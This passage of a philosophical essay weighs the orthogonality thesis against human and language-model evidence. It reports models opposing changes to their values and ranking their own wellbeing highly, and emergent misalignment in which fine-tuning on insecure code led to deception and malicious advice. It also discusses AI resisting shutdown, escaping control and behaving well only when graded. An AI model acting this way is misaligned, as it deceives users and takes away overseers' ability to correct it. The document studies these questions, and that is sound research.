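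Comparing the extremes exaggerates how much equally able models differ, because GPT-5 Nano is a small, cheap model and Opus 4.6 was among the strongest. The strongest models also played only against fixed strategies, with one trial for each combination of game and opponent, while the smaller ones also played one another. Among leading models, the range was narrower, from 48 per cent for GPT-5.4 to 71.5 per cent for Opus 4.6, with Gemini 3 Pro at 56 per cent. The difference in opponents can't explain GPT-5 Nano's result, however, since it cooperated only 2 per cent of the time even after its opponent had just cooperated.

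Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time in each of the first nine rounds and never in the tenth and last. Opus 4.6 cooperated 57 per cent of the time in the last round, when people usually cooperate 10 to 20 per cent of the time. Affonso suggests that Anthropic's training led its models to value cooperation for its own sake, but accepts that they may just not apply the argument for defecting at the end. Even if he is right, the models could value cooperation without caring about the other player.

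### Whether models' values become more alike

Games measure a narrow kind of conduct. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika and colleagues looked for broader values by asking 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as a fall in global poverty or receiving a kayak. They used thousands of these choices to calculate how each model ranked 500 outcomes. More capable models made more consistent choices, and their rankings were more alike.

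The convergence claim predicts this kind of result, but the values were not all benevolent. GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives and that its own wellbeing mattered more than that of a middle-class American. More capable models were generally less attracted to outcomes that gave them power through force, but they were also more opposed to having their values changed.

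These figures come from curves that the researchers fitted to hypothetical choices. GPT-4o may deny that it values one nationality above another when asked directly, and it is not obvious whether the denial or the choices better predict what it would do. Either way, the choices don't suggest that it has reasoned its way to impartial concern for everyone.

Mazeika and colleagues think the models' values become similar mainly because the models learn from much of the same text. If so, their agreement is weak evidence that the values are correct, as it would be among societies that copied one another. It also can't show what a reasoner would come to want if it had never read anything by a human.

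Later training can also change a model's values. When Mazeika and colleagues trained a small Llama model to match the preferences of a simulated citizens' assembly, its agreement with the assembly rose from 73 to 91 per cent. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) found that values clustered more tightly in successive generations of the GPT, Qwen and Llama families. But the training that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant shifted those values in different directions in different models.

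### Models trained to write unsafe code

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o and several other models to write code with security flaws for users who hadn't asked for flawed code. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes how the models then gave malicious advice, behaved deceptively and expressed harmful preferences in conversations unrelated to programming. Researchers call this broader, unintended change in conduct emergent misalignment.

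Betley and colleagues also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that users had requested for teaching purposes. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that neither led to the same misbehaviour, and that the effect was strongest in GPT-4o and a Qwen model built for programming. Because the code in the teaching version was also insecure, the flaws alone can't have caused the change. It seems to have mattered that the assistant in the original examples gave users potentially harmful code without warning them.

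Later work supports this interpretation. *Follow the Gradient* cites researchers who found patterns of activity inside models that correspond to a "misaligned persona" and could control the misbehaviour by altering them. On this account, the training examples make the model more likely to produce what a malicious character would write, whatever the topic. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), researchers have produced the same effect with bad medical advice and examples of cheating on tasks, and have also found it in reasoning models.

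The effect doesn't appear in every model. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites an attempt to reproduce it in 12 models with public weights. That attempt found consistent misalignment in only two, with the effect concentrated in the largest models. The effect is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) warns that reported rates depend on the judge and the scoring threshold, and that extra training can damage a model's abilities in ways that look like ill will. For example, a model may recommend a dangerous dose because it has become malicious or just because it has become worse at medicine.

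Loss of ability is a less convincing explanation for deception, which takes some skill. These models also probably kept most of what they had learned about ethics from billions of words, since their training in writing bad code was short, but this knowledge did not keep them behaving well. Greater ability does not seem to have protected the largest models in the 12-model study either.

If training a model to harm people in one area makes it behave worse in many others, as these experiments suggest, then training it to treat people well in a few areas may also improve its behaviour much more widely. Developers would then not have to foresee every situation in which a model might do harm, but they would still have to choose the right examples.

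## What the human evidence implies for the orthogonality thesis

A little training in writing unsafe code made some language models malicious, so a capable model won't necessarily behave well. Both sides of the dispute about the orthogonality thesis could accept this. They often have different versions of the thesis in mind, and evidence that settles one version may be irrelevant to another.

### Three versions of the thesis

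| Version | What it claims |
|---|---|
| Possibility | A highly intelligent agent could have almost any final goal. |
| Independence | Within some group of minds, ability and goals are uncorrelated. |
| Practical | The methods people are likely to use could easily produce a very capable system with harmful goals. |

Bostrom's thesis is the possibility version. He allows a few exceptions, such as an agent with an urgent desire to be stupid, which might not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General purpose intelligence*, also sets aside goals too complicated for any agent to use. He points out that anyone who rejects the thesis with these exceptions has to believe that there is some ordinary goal for which a whole society, with a million years and enormous resources, could never build an effective agent.

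One capable and uncaring person is enough to show that human-level intelligence can go with indifference to others. Otto Rasch, who had two doctorates and commanded the killers at Babi Yar, is an imperfect example because he may still have cared about his family. Research on psychopathy offers closer examples, since callousness has almost no correlation with intelligence. Armstrong adds that it should be possible to build an AI with a goal similar to any that a person has had, if necessary by copying that person's brain. Those goals range from those of saints to those of serial killers, but nobody has ever cared only about paperclips, and no human is superintelligent. The rest of the thesis's possibility version therefore depends on other arguments, such as the one about the million-year project.

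The human findings count against the independence version, at least for humans. Among Swedish men, the correlation between ability and giving to charity was 0.19. If benevolence itself correlated with ability that strongly, more able people would be somewhat more benevolent on average, but people of equal ability would still vary in benevolence about 98% as much as people in general (√(1 − 0.19²) ≈ 0.98). Convergence would require this variation to shrink as ability rose, and a correlation alone doesn't show that it does.

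A correlation also depends on which population it describes. To say whether ability and goals are correlated among all possible minds, we would have to decide how common each kind of mind is, and there is no obvious way to do that.

The practical version of the orthogonality thesis matters most to people who build or regulate AI. In 2012, Bostrom thought it would be easier to create a machine whose only goal was to calculate the digits of pi than one with human values. Developers now start by training models on human writing, so a machine that resembles people in some ways may be the easier one to build. Whether that resemblance would make it benevolent depends on what causes people to care about others, and on whether its training includes the same causes.

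### Whether learning about people brings concern for them

Railton (2020) argues in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* that intelligence and moral sensitivity may have a common root. A baby has to work out how her world behaves, and the people in it matter most to her. To predict them, she has to learn what they want and believe, including when it differs from her own wants and beliefs. She also has to trust people before she knows whether they are reliable, because otherwise she would never find out. Later she can trust some people more than others.

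Two-year-old children and chimpanzees solve problems on their own about equally well. But unlike even adult chimpanzees, the children readily join others in a shared task and share what they gain. Railton thinks this willingness made language and accumulated knowledge possible, so he counts it as part of human intelligence. If moral sensitivity in machines also comes from this willingness, developers could not remove that sensitivity without damaging the machines' other abilities.

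Railton also thinks that people use their general understanding of others to make moral judgements. He polled his students about two variations on the runaway trolley problem. In one, you beckon to a large man, who steps onto the track and stops the trolley before it hits five workers. In the other, you wave the five workers off the track, but another man sees you waving and steps onto it. Either way, five people live and one dies. Yet 60 to 70 per cent of the students said you should not beckon, while 70 to 90 per cent said you should wave. Most also said they would trust a roommate less for beckoning, but not for waving. Railton suggests that the students were asking what sort of person would do such a thing. He calls these polls only suggestive.

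Railton's argument gives good reason to expect that a machine that learns as children do will notice what matters to people. But he defines moral sensitivity as both detecting what matters and responding to it appropriately, and prediction requires only detection. A con artist may notice a widow's loneliness as quickly as her best friend does. Railton is right that a machine could give people's goals weight for their own sake, but it could also predict those goals accurately without giving them any weight.

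His partial answer about con artists is that manipulative people can do well for themselves, but they exploit communities they could not have built. There is no known society in which most people play trust games selfishly. Self-driving cars would also learn to drive more safely by sharing their data than by each using its own to gain an advantage. This explains why a community needs cooperative members, but it doesn't show that every capable member will be cooperative. A machine could also learn from a community's books without joining it.

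Railton ends by suggesting that humans are worth more to a superintelligence as partners than as "peons or fodder". A selfish machine could agree, as long as people offered something it couldn't get more easily without them.

Dung notes that Railton's argument is compatible with the possibility version, because Railton doesn't claim that every way of building a superintelligence would make it moral. If the argument succeeds, it counts against the practical version.

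### Whether a general intelligence would reconsider its goals

The usual argument that AI could end humanity combines the orthogonality thesis with the premise that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would escape human control. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) accept both, but think "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. A machine that escapes control needs general intelligence, like a human's but greater, whereas the orthogonality thesis concerns instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end.

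Müller and Cannon imagine a superhuman program for the board game Go. People who worry about AI suppose it could realise that it can't win if someone turns it off, and perhaps that killing everyone would improve its chances. To have these thoughts, it has to look beyond the game. An adult playing chess with a small child can do that too, and may let the child win because she decides the point is for both of them to have fun. Müller and Cannon ask why a program that could think of killing its opponents couldn't also think that some things matter more than winning at Go.

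Someone who thinks a superintelligent AI would keep its goal has to say that the AI could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. Müller and Cannon reply that people do reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, argues that a superintelligence could reconsider its goals but would rarely change them. It needs a standard to compare two goals, and its current goal supplies that standard. A paperclip maximiser wondering whether to protect ecosystems instead would ask which choice leads to more paperclips. Häggström describes one case in which it would switch goals for the sake of paperclips. A more powerful machine threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser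 adopts the new goal, and offers to maintain a mountain of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does.

Dung argues that moral knowledge gives a superintelligence no motive if nothing it already wants depends on being moral. Dung compares such a system to a footballer who wants his team to win. The footballer has a reason not to let that goal change, because he might then join the other side.

But people do let their goals change, sometimes knowingly. In one of Bostrom's examples, someone who doesn't particularly like children decides to have one, expecting to come to value the child for its own sake. If she reasoned like the footballer, she would see that future love as a threat to what she wants now.

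Dung offers two replies. One is to count only basic biological drives as people's final goals, since nobody gives up the goal of breathing. This makes human goals look stable, but hunger strikers show that people can override even a basic drive for a cause. Stability also matters less under this definition. If a person can go from cruelty to kindness without changing any final goal, we can't infer much about how an agent will treat others from the fact that its final goals are fixed.

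His other reply is that AI systems may differ from people. In reinforcement learning, developers specify a reward, and the system learns to get as much of it as possible. They can train a system to pursue almost any reward with great skill, even video game points that it scores by moving in circles forever. Dung leaves open whether every reward could be used to train broad, real-world ability. A system's goals may also differ from what its training rewarded, just as many people use contraception even though natural selection favoured those who left more descendants.

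Häggström explains human changes of heart by saying that people don't know clearly what they want, so they try out goals until one suits them. Bostrom suggests that a future parent may already want to become someone who loves a child. On both accounts, people revise their goals because of something they already care about. Thomas Clarkson, who gave up a career in the Church to fight the slave trade, fits these accounts well because the evidence of cruelty horrified him. The studies of toddlers, offenders and ethics students contain no clear case of someone who cared about nobody and came to care through argument.

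An agent has a strong reason to protect its goals only if they are clear, and a trained system's goals may be as muddled as a person's. Häggström admits that his reply to Müller and Cannon is slightly circular, because it assumes that a superintelligence could have a stable goal like making paperclips. Müller and Cannon may therefore be right that reflection could change a machine's goals. But they give much less reason to expect the change to be an improvement, since a machine with conflicting goals could resolve the conflict by dropping the kinder one.

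### Whether moral facts would motivate a superintelligence

A machine might change for the better if it discovered moral facts that moved it to act. Häggström raised this possibility in *Challenges to the Omohundro-Bostrom framework for AI motivations* (2019), though he doubts that it is true. It requires three things:

1. Moral realism is true, so there are objective moral facts.
2. Any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them.
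3. Any sufficiently intelligent agent that knows them is compelled to act on them.

Häggström calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order". Its third part is a strong form of moral internalism, the view that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be right necessarily has a reason or some motivation to do it.

Dung cites a 2020 survey of philosophers to show that moral realism and internalism are each fairly popular. Among specialists in metaethics, the field that studies what moral judgements are, 65.35 per cent accepted or leaned towards moral realism. In the same group, 41.18 per cent accepted or leaned towards internalism, and 44.80 per cent towards externalism, which denies it. If the two opinions were unrelated, about 0.65 × 0.41 = 27 per cent would hold both. Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, so the true share is probably lower.

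PhilPeople's *Survey Results* report that 69 per cent of philosophers favoured cognitivism, usually defined as the view that moral judgements express beliefs. Beliefs can be true or false even if no one can find out which, and the survey had no question on whether people can know moral truths. The share of philosophers who favour a view also isn't the probability that it is correct.

Many internalists also hold a weaker view than the argument needs. Some say that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and many accept that other desires can outweigh the motivation. Someone who believes she ought to visit a friend in hospital can feel some motivation to go and still stay at home. A superintelligence might likewise judge that it ought to do something and fail to do it, with larger consequences.

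The forum post *If Moral Realism is true, then the Orthogonality Thesis is false* argues that superintelligent agents will probably be moral, because more intelligent agents tend to have more true beliefs, including moral ones, and moral beliefs tend to shape goals. One reader replied that each step describes only a tendency, which other influences could outweigh. The human figures support this objection, since the correlation between ability and conduct that runs through moral reasoning is only about 0.06.

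Dung grants the strongest form of internalism in the main answer. Suppose Victor, an ethics professor, writes excellent papers on why cruelty is wrong but isn't moved by them at all. He is an amoralist. Bromwich (2013) notes that externalists offer psychopaths and people with depression as real examples of people who judge an act to be right but have no motivation to do it. Strong internalists accept that people like Victor could exist, but say he doesn't sincerely judge cruelty to be wrong. He may only be reporting what other people call wrong, or he may not fully understand the word.

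A superintelligence could be like Victor. It could say that killing is wrong and then kill everyone, and the internalist would conclude only that it had not made a sincere moral judgement. Internalism defines what counts as a sincere moral judgement, and that definition would not prevent the killing.

A realist can answer that if Victor doesn't really grasp that cruelty is wrong, he is missing a truth that a superintelligence would not miss. The dispute then depends on whether an agent needs that truth to be good at achieving its goals. Bostrom argues that it may not, because an agent could be flawless at prediction and planning while lacking some faculty it would need to understand moral facts fully. Victor can predict which acts people will condemn, how the victims will feel and what both groups will do next. It is hard to think of a plan that would fail just because he is unmoved, though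 a convincing example would greatly strengthen the realist's case.

Psychologists haven't settled whether moral beliefs can motivate people on their own. Brain research may show that desires precede normal action, but many philosophers on both sides already accept this (May 2012, *Moral judgment and motivation*). They disagree about whether a person must already have a suitable desire, or whether coming to believe that an act is right can create one.

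Even if all three parts of the Tall Order are true, humans might not benefit. Häggström recalls that Bostrom considered what would follow if pleasure were the only good. A superintelligence would then have moral reasons to turn all the matter it could into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which would not be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise that would leave people the Milky Way.

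### What else shapes children as they learn to reason

While children are learning to reason, many other influences lead them to treat people well. The table compares five of these influences with a language model's situation.

| Cause | In a child's life | In a language model's training and use |
|---|---|---|
| Evolved sympathy | Babies get upset when others cry. | The model has no evolved feelings, but has read many descriptions of them. |
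| Dependence on carers | She needs adults for years, and they usually love her. | It needs its developers' computers, but has no childhood in which to form a bond with them. |
| Rough equality of power | Other people can refuse, retaliate or leave. | Its developers can retrain it or switch it off, at least for now. |
| Punishment | Adults and other children object when she hurts someone. | Training makes bad answers less likely. |
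| Reputation | People remember how she treated them. | Users and developers can stop using it, though it may not remember them. |

Bostrom thinks even aliens from a social species might feel loyalty to their group or care about their reputation, because evolution would probably have given them such motives. An artificial mind need not have any of these motives. A reader of the forum post on moral realism asked whether an artificial general intelligence would be social, and whether it would count humans as part of its group.

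Equality of power may be the hardest of the five to reproduce. Railton cites research on hunter-gatherers, who seem to have avoided the dominance hierarchies of the great apes and stayed fairly equal for millennia by returning favours over long periods and through other people. In later lectures described by the Oxford blog Practical Ethics, he proposed a social contract between humans and AI agents. People can hold one another to such a contract because they need one another. A machine that no longer needed people could ignore it, and that is when its conduct would matter most.

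Punishment is closer to what already happens in model training. Threats may teach a child to behave only while a parent is watching, and training could similarly produce a model that behaves well only when it predicts that its output will be graded. But training changes how the model works, whereas a parent can only influence what a child feels and thinks. Developers might therefore be able to produce a concern for others in models that scolding could not produce in a child.

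The best argument for transfer is that models learn from human writing. Bostrom allowed that a digital copy of a human brain might inherit the person's motives, although the copying or later improvements could corrupt them. A language model is a much less direct copy, but the people who wrote its training text had parents, friends and reputations. To predict how a kind nurse would finish a letter to a frightened patient, a model has to learn a lot about how kind people respond, so it may pick up some of the results of a human upbringing without having had one. The experiments with unsafe code add some support, since a little extra training could also bring out a kind character.

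But the same human writing also teaches a model how bullies and swindlers talk, and a model that can write like a kind nurse need not care about patients. Some models rarely cooperate in economic games and others usually do, although all have presumably learned from large amounts of human writing. Later training probably explains much of the difference. If developers come to rely less on human writing and more on rewards for finishing tasks, that writing may have less influence.

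Researchers could test how much the training text matters by training two groups of models to similar levels of ability, one on ordinary text and the other on text with nearly all signs of concern for others removed. If the second group also treated people better as it became more capable, without any training to do so, that would be strong evidence that ability itself has some effect. The experiment would be difficult because concern for others appears in almost everything people write.

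### The best remaining argument on each side

Armstrong's argument about designers is probably the strongest remaining argument for the orthogonality thesis. Suppose someone wants to build a superintelligence with a cruel goal. If all superintelligences end up benevolent, she must fail every time, even if she knows her machine might turn kind and does everything she can to prevent it. Armstrong also asks why machines that drift from their intended goals should all end up with the same ones, when accidents and mistakes could just as easily lead them to different goals. The experiments with unsafe code make the designer's task look easier.

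Convergence is easier to defend if the claim covers only the systems people are likely to build. Most developers want their machines to treat people well, and they train them on human writing and in conversation with humans. If Railton is right, learning to work with people may also strengthen any concern for them that the machines have acquired. On this view, the weak links between ability and good conduct in humans are a modest reason for hope, because these machines would share some of the causes of those links. But a defender who argues this way has given up the claim that capable reasoners become benevolent whatever their initial goals.

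Häggström describes a possibility between the two positions, which he credits to Armstrong. An agent that revises its goals might eventually settle on one. If the orthogonality thesis is right, it could settle on almost any goal, and if the Tall Order is right, on only one. But reasoners could also tend to settle on one of a handful of goals, and an agent's starting point might determine which one it reached. A reasoner that began with some sympathy for others might extend it to strangers, as Clarkson did, while an equally able one that began with none might settle on a goal in which other people didn't matter.
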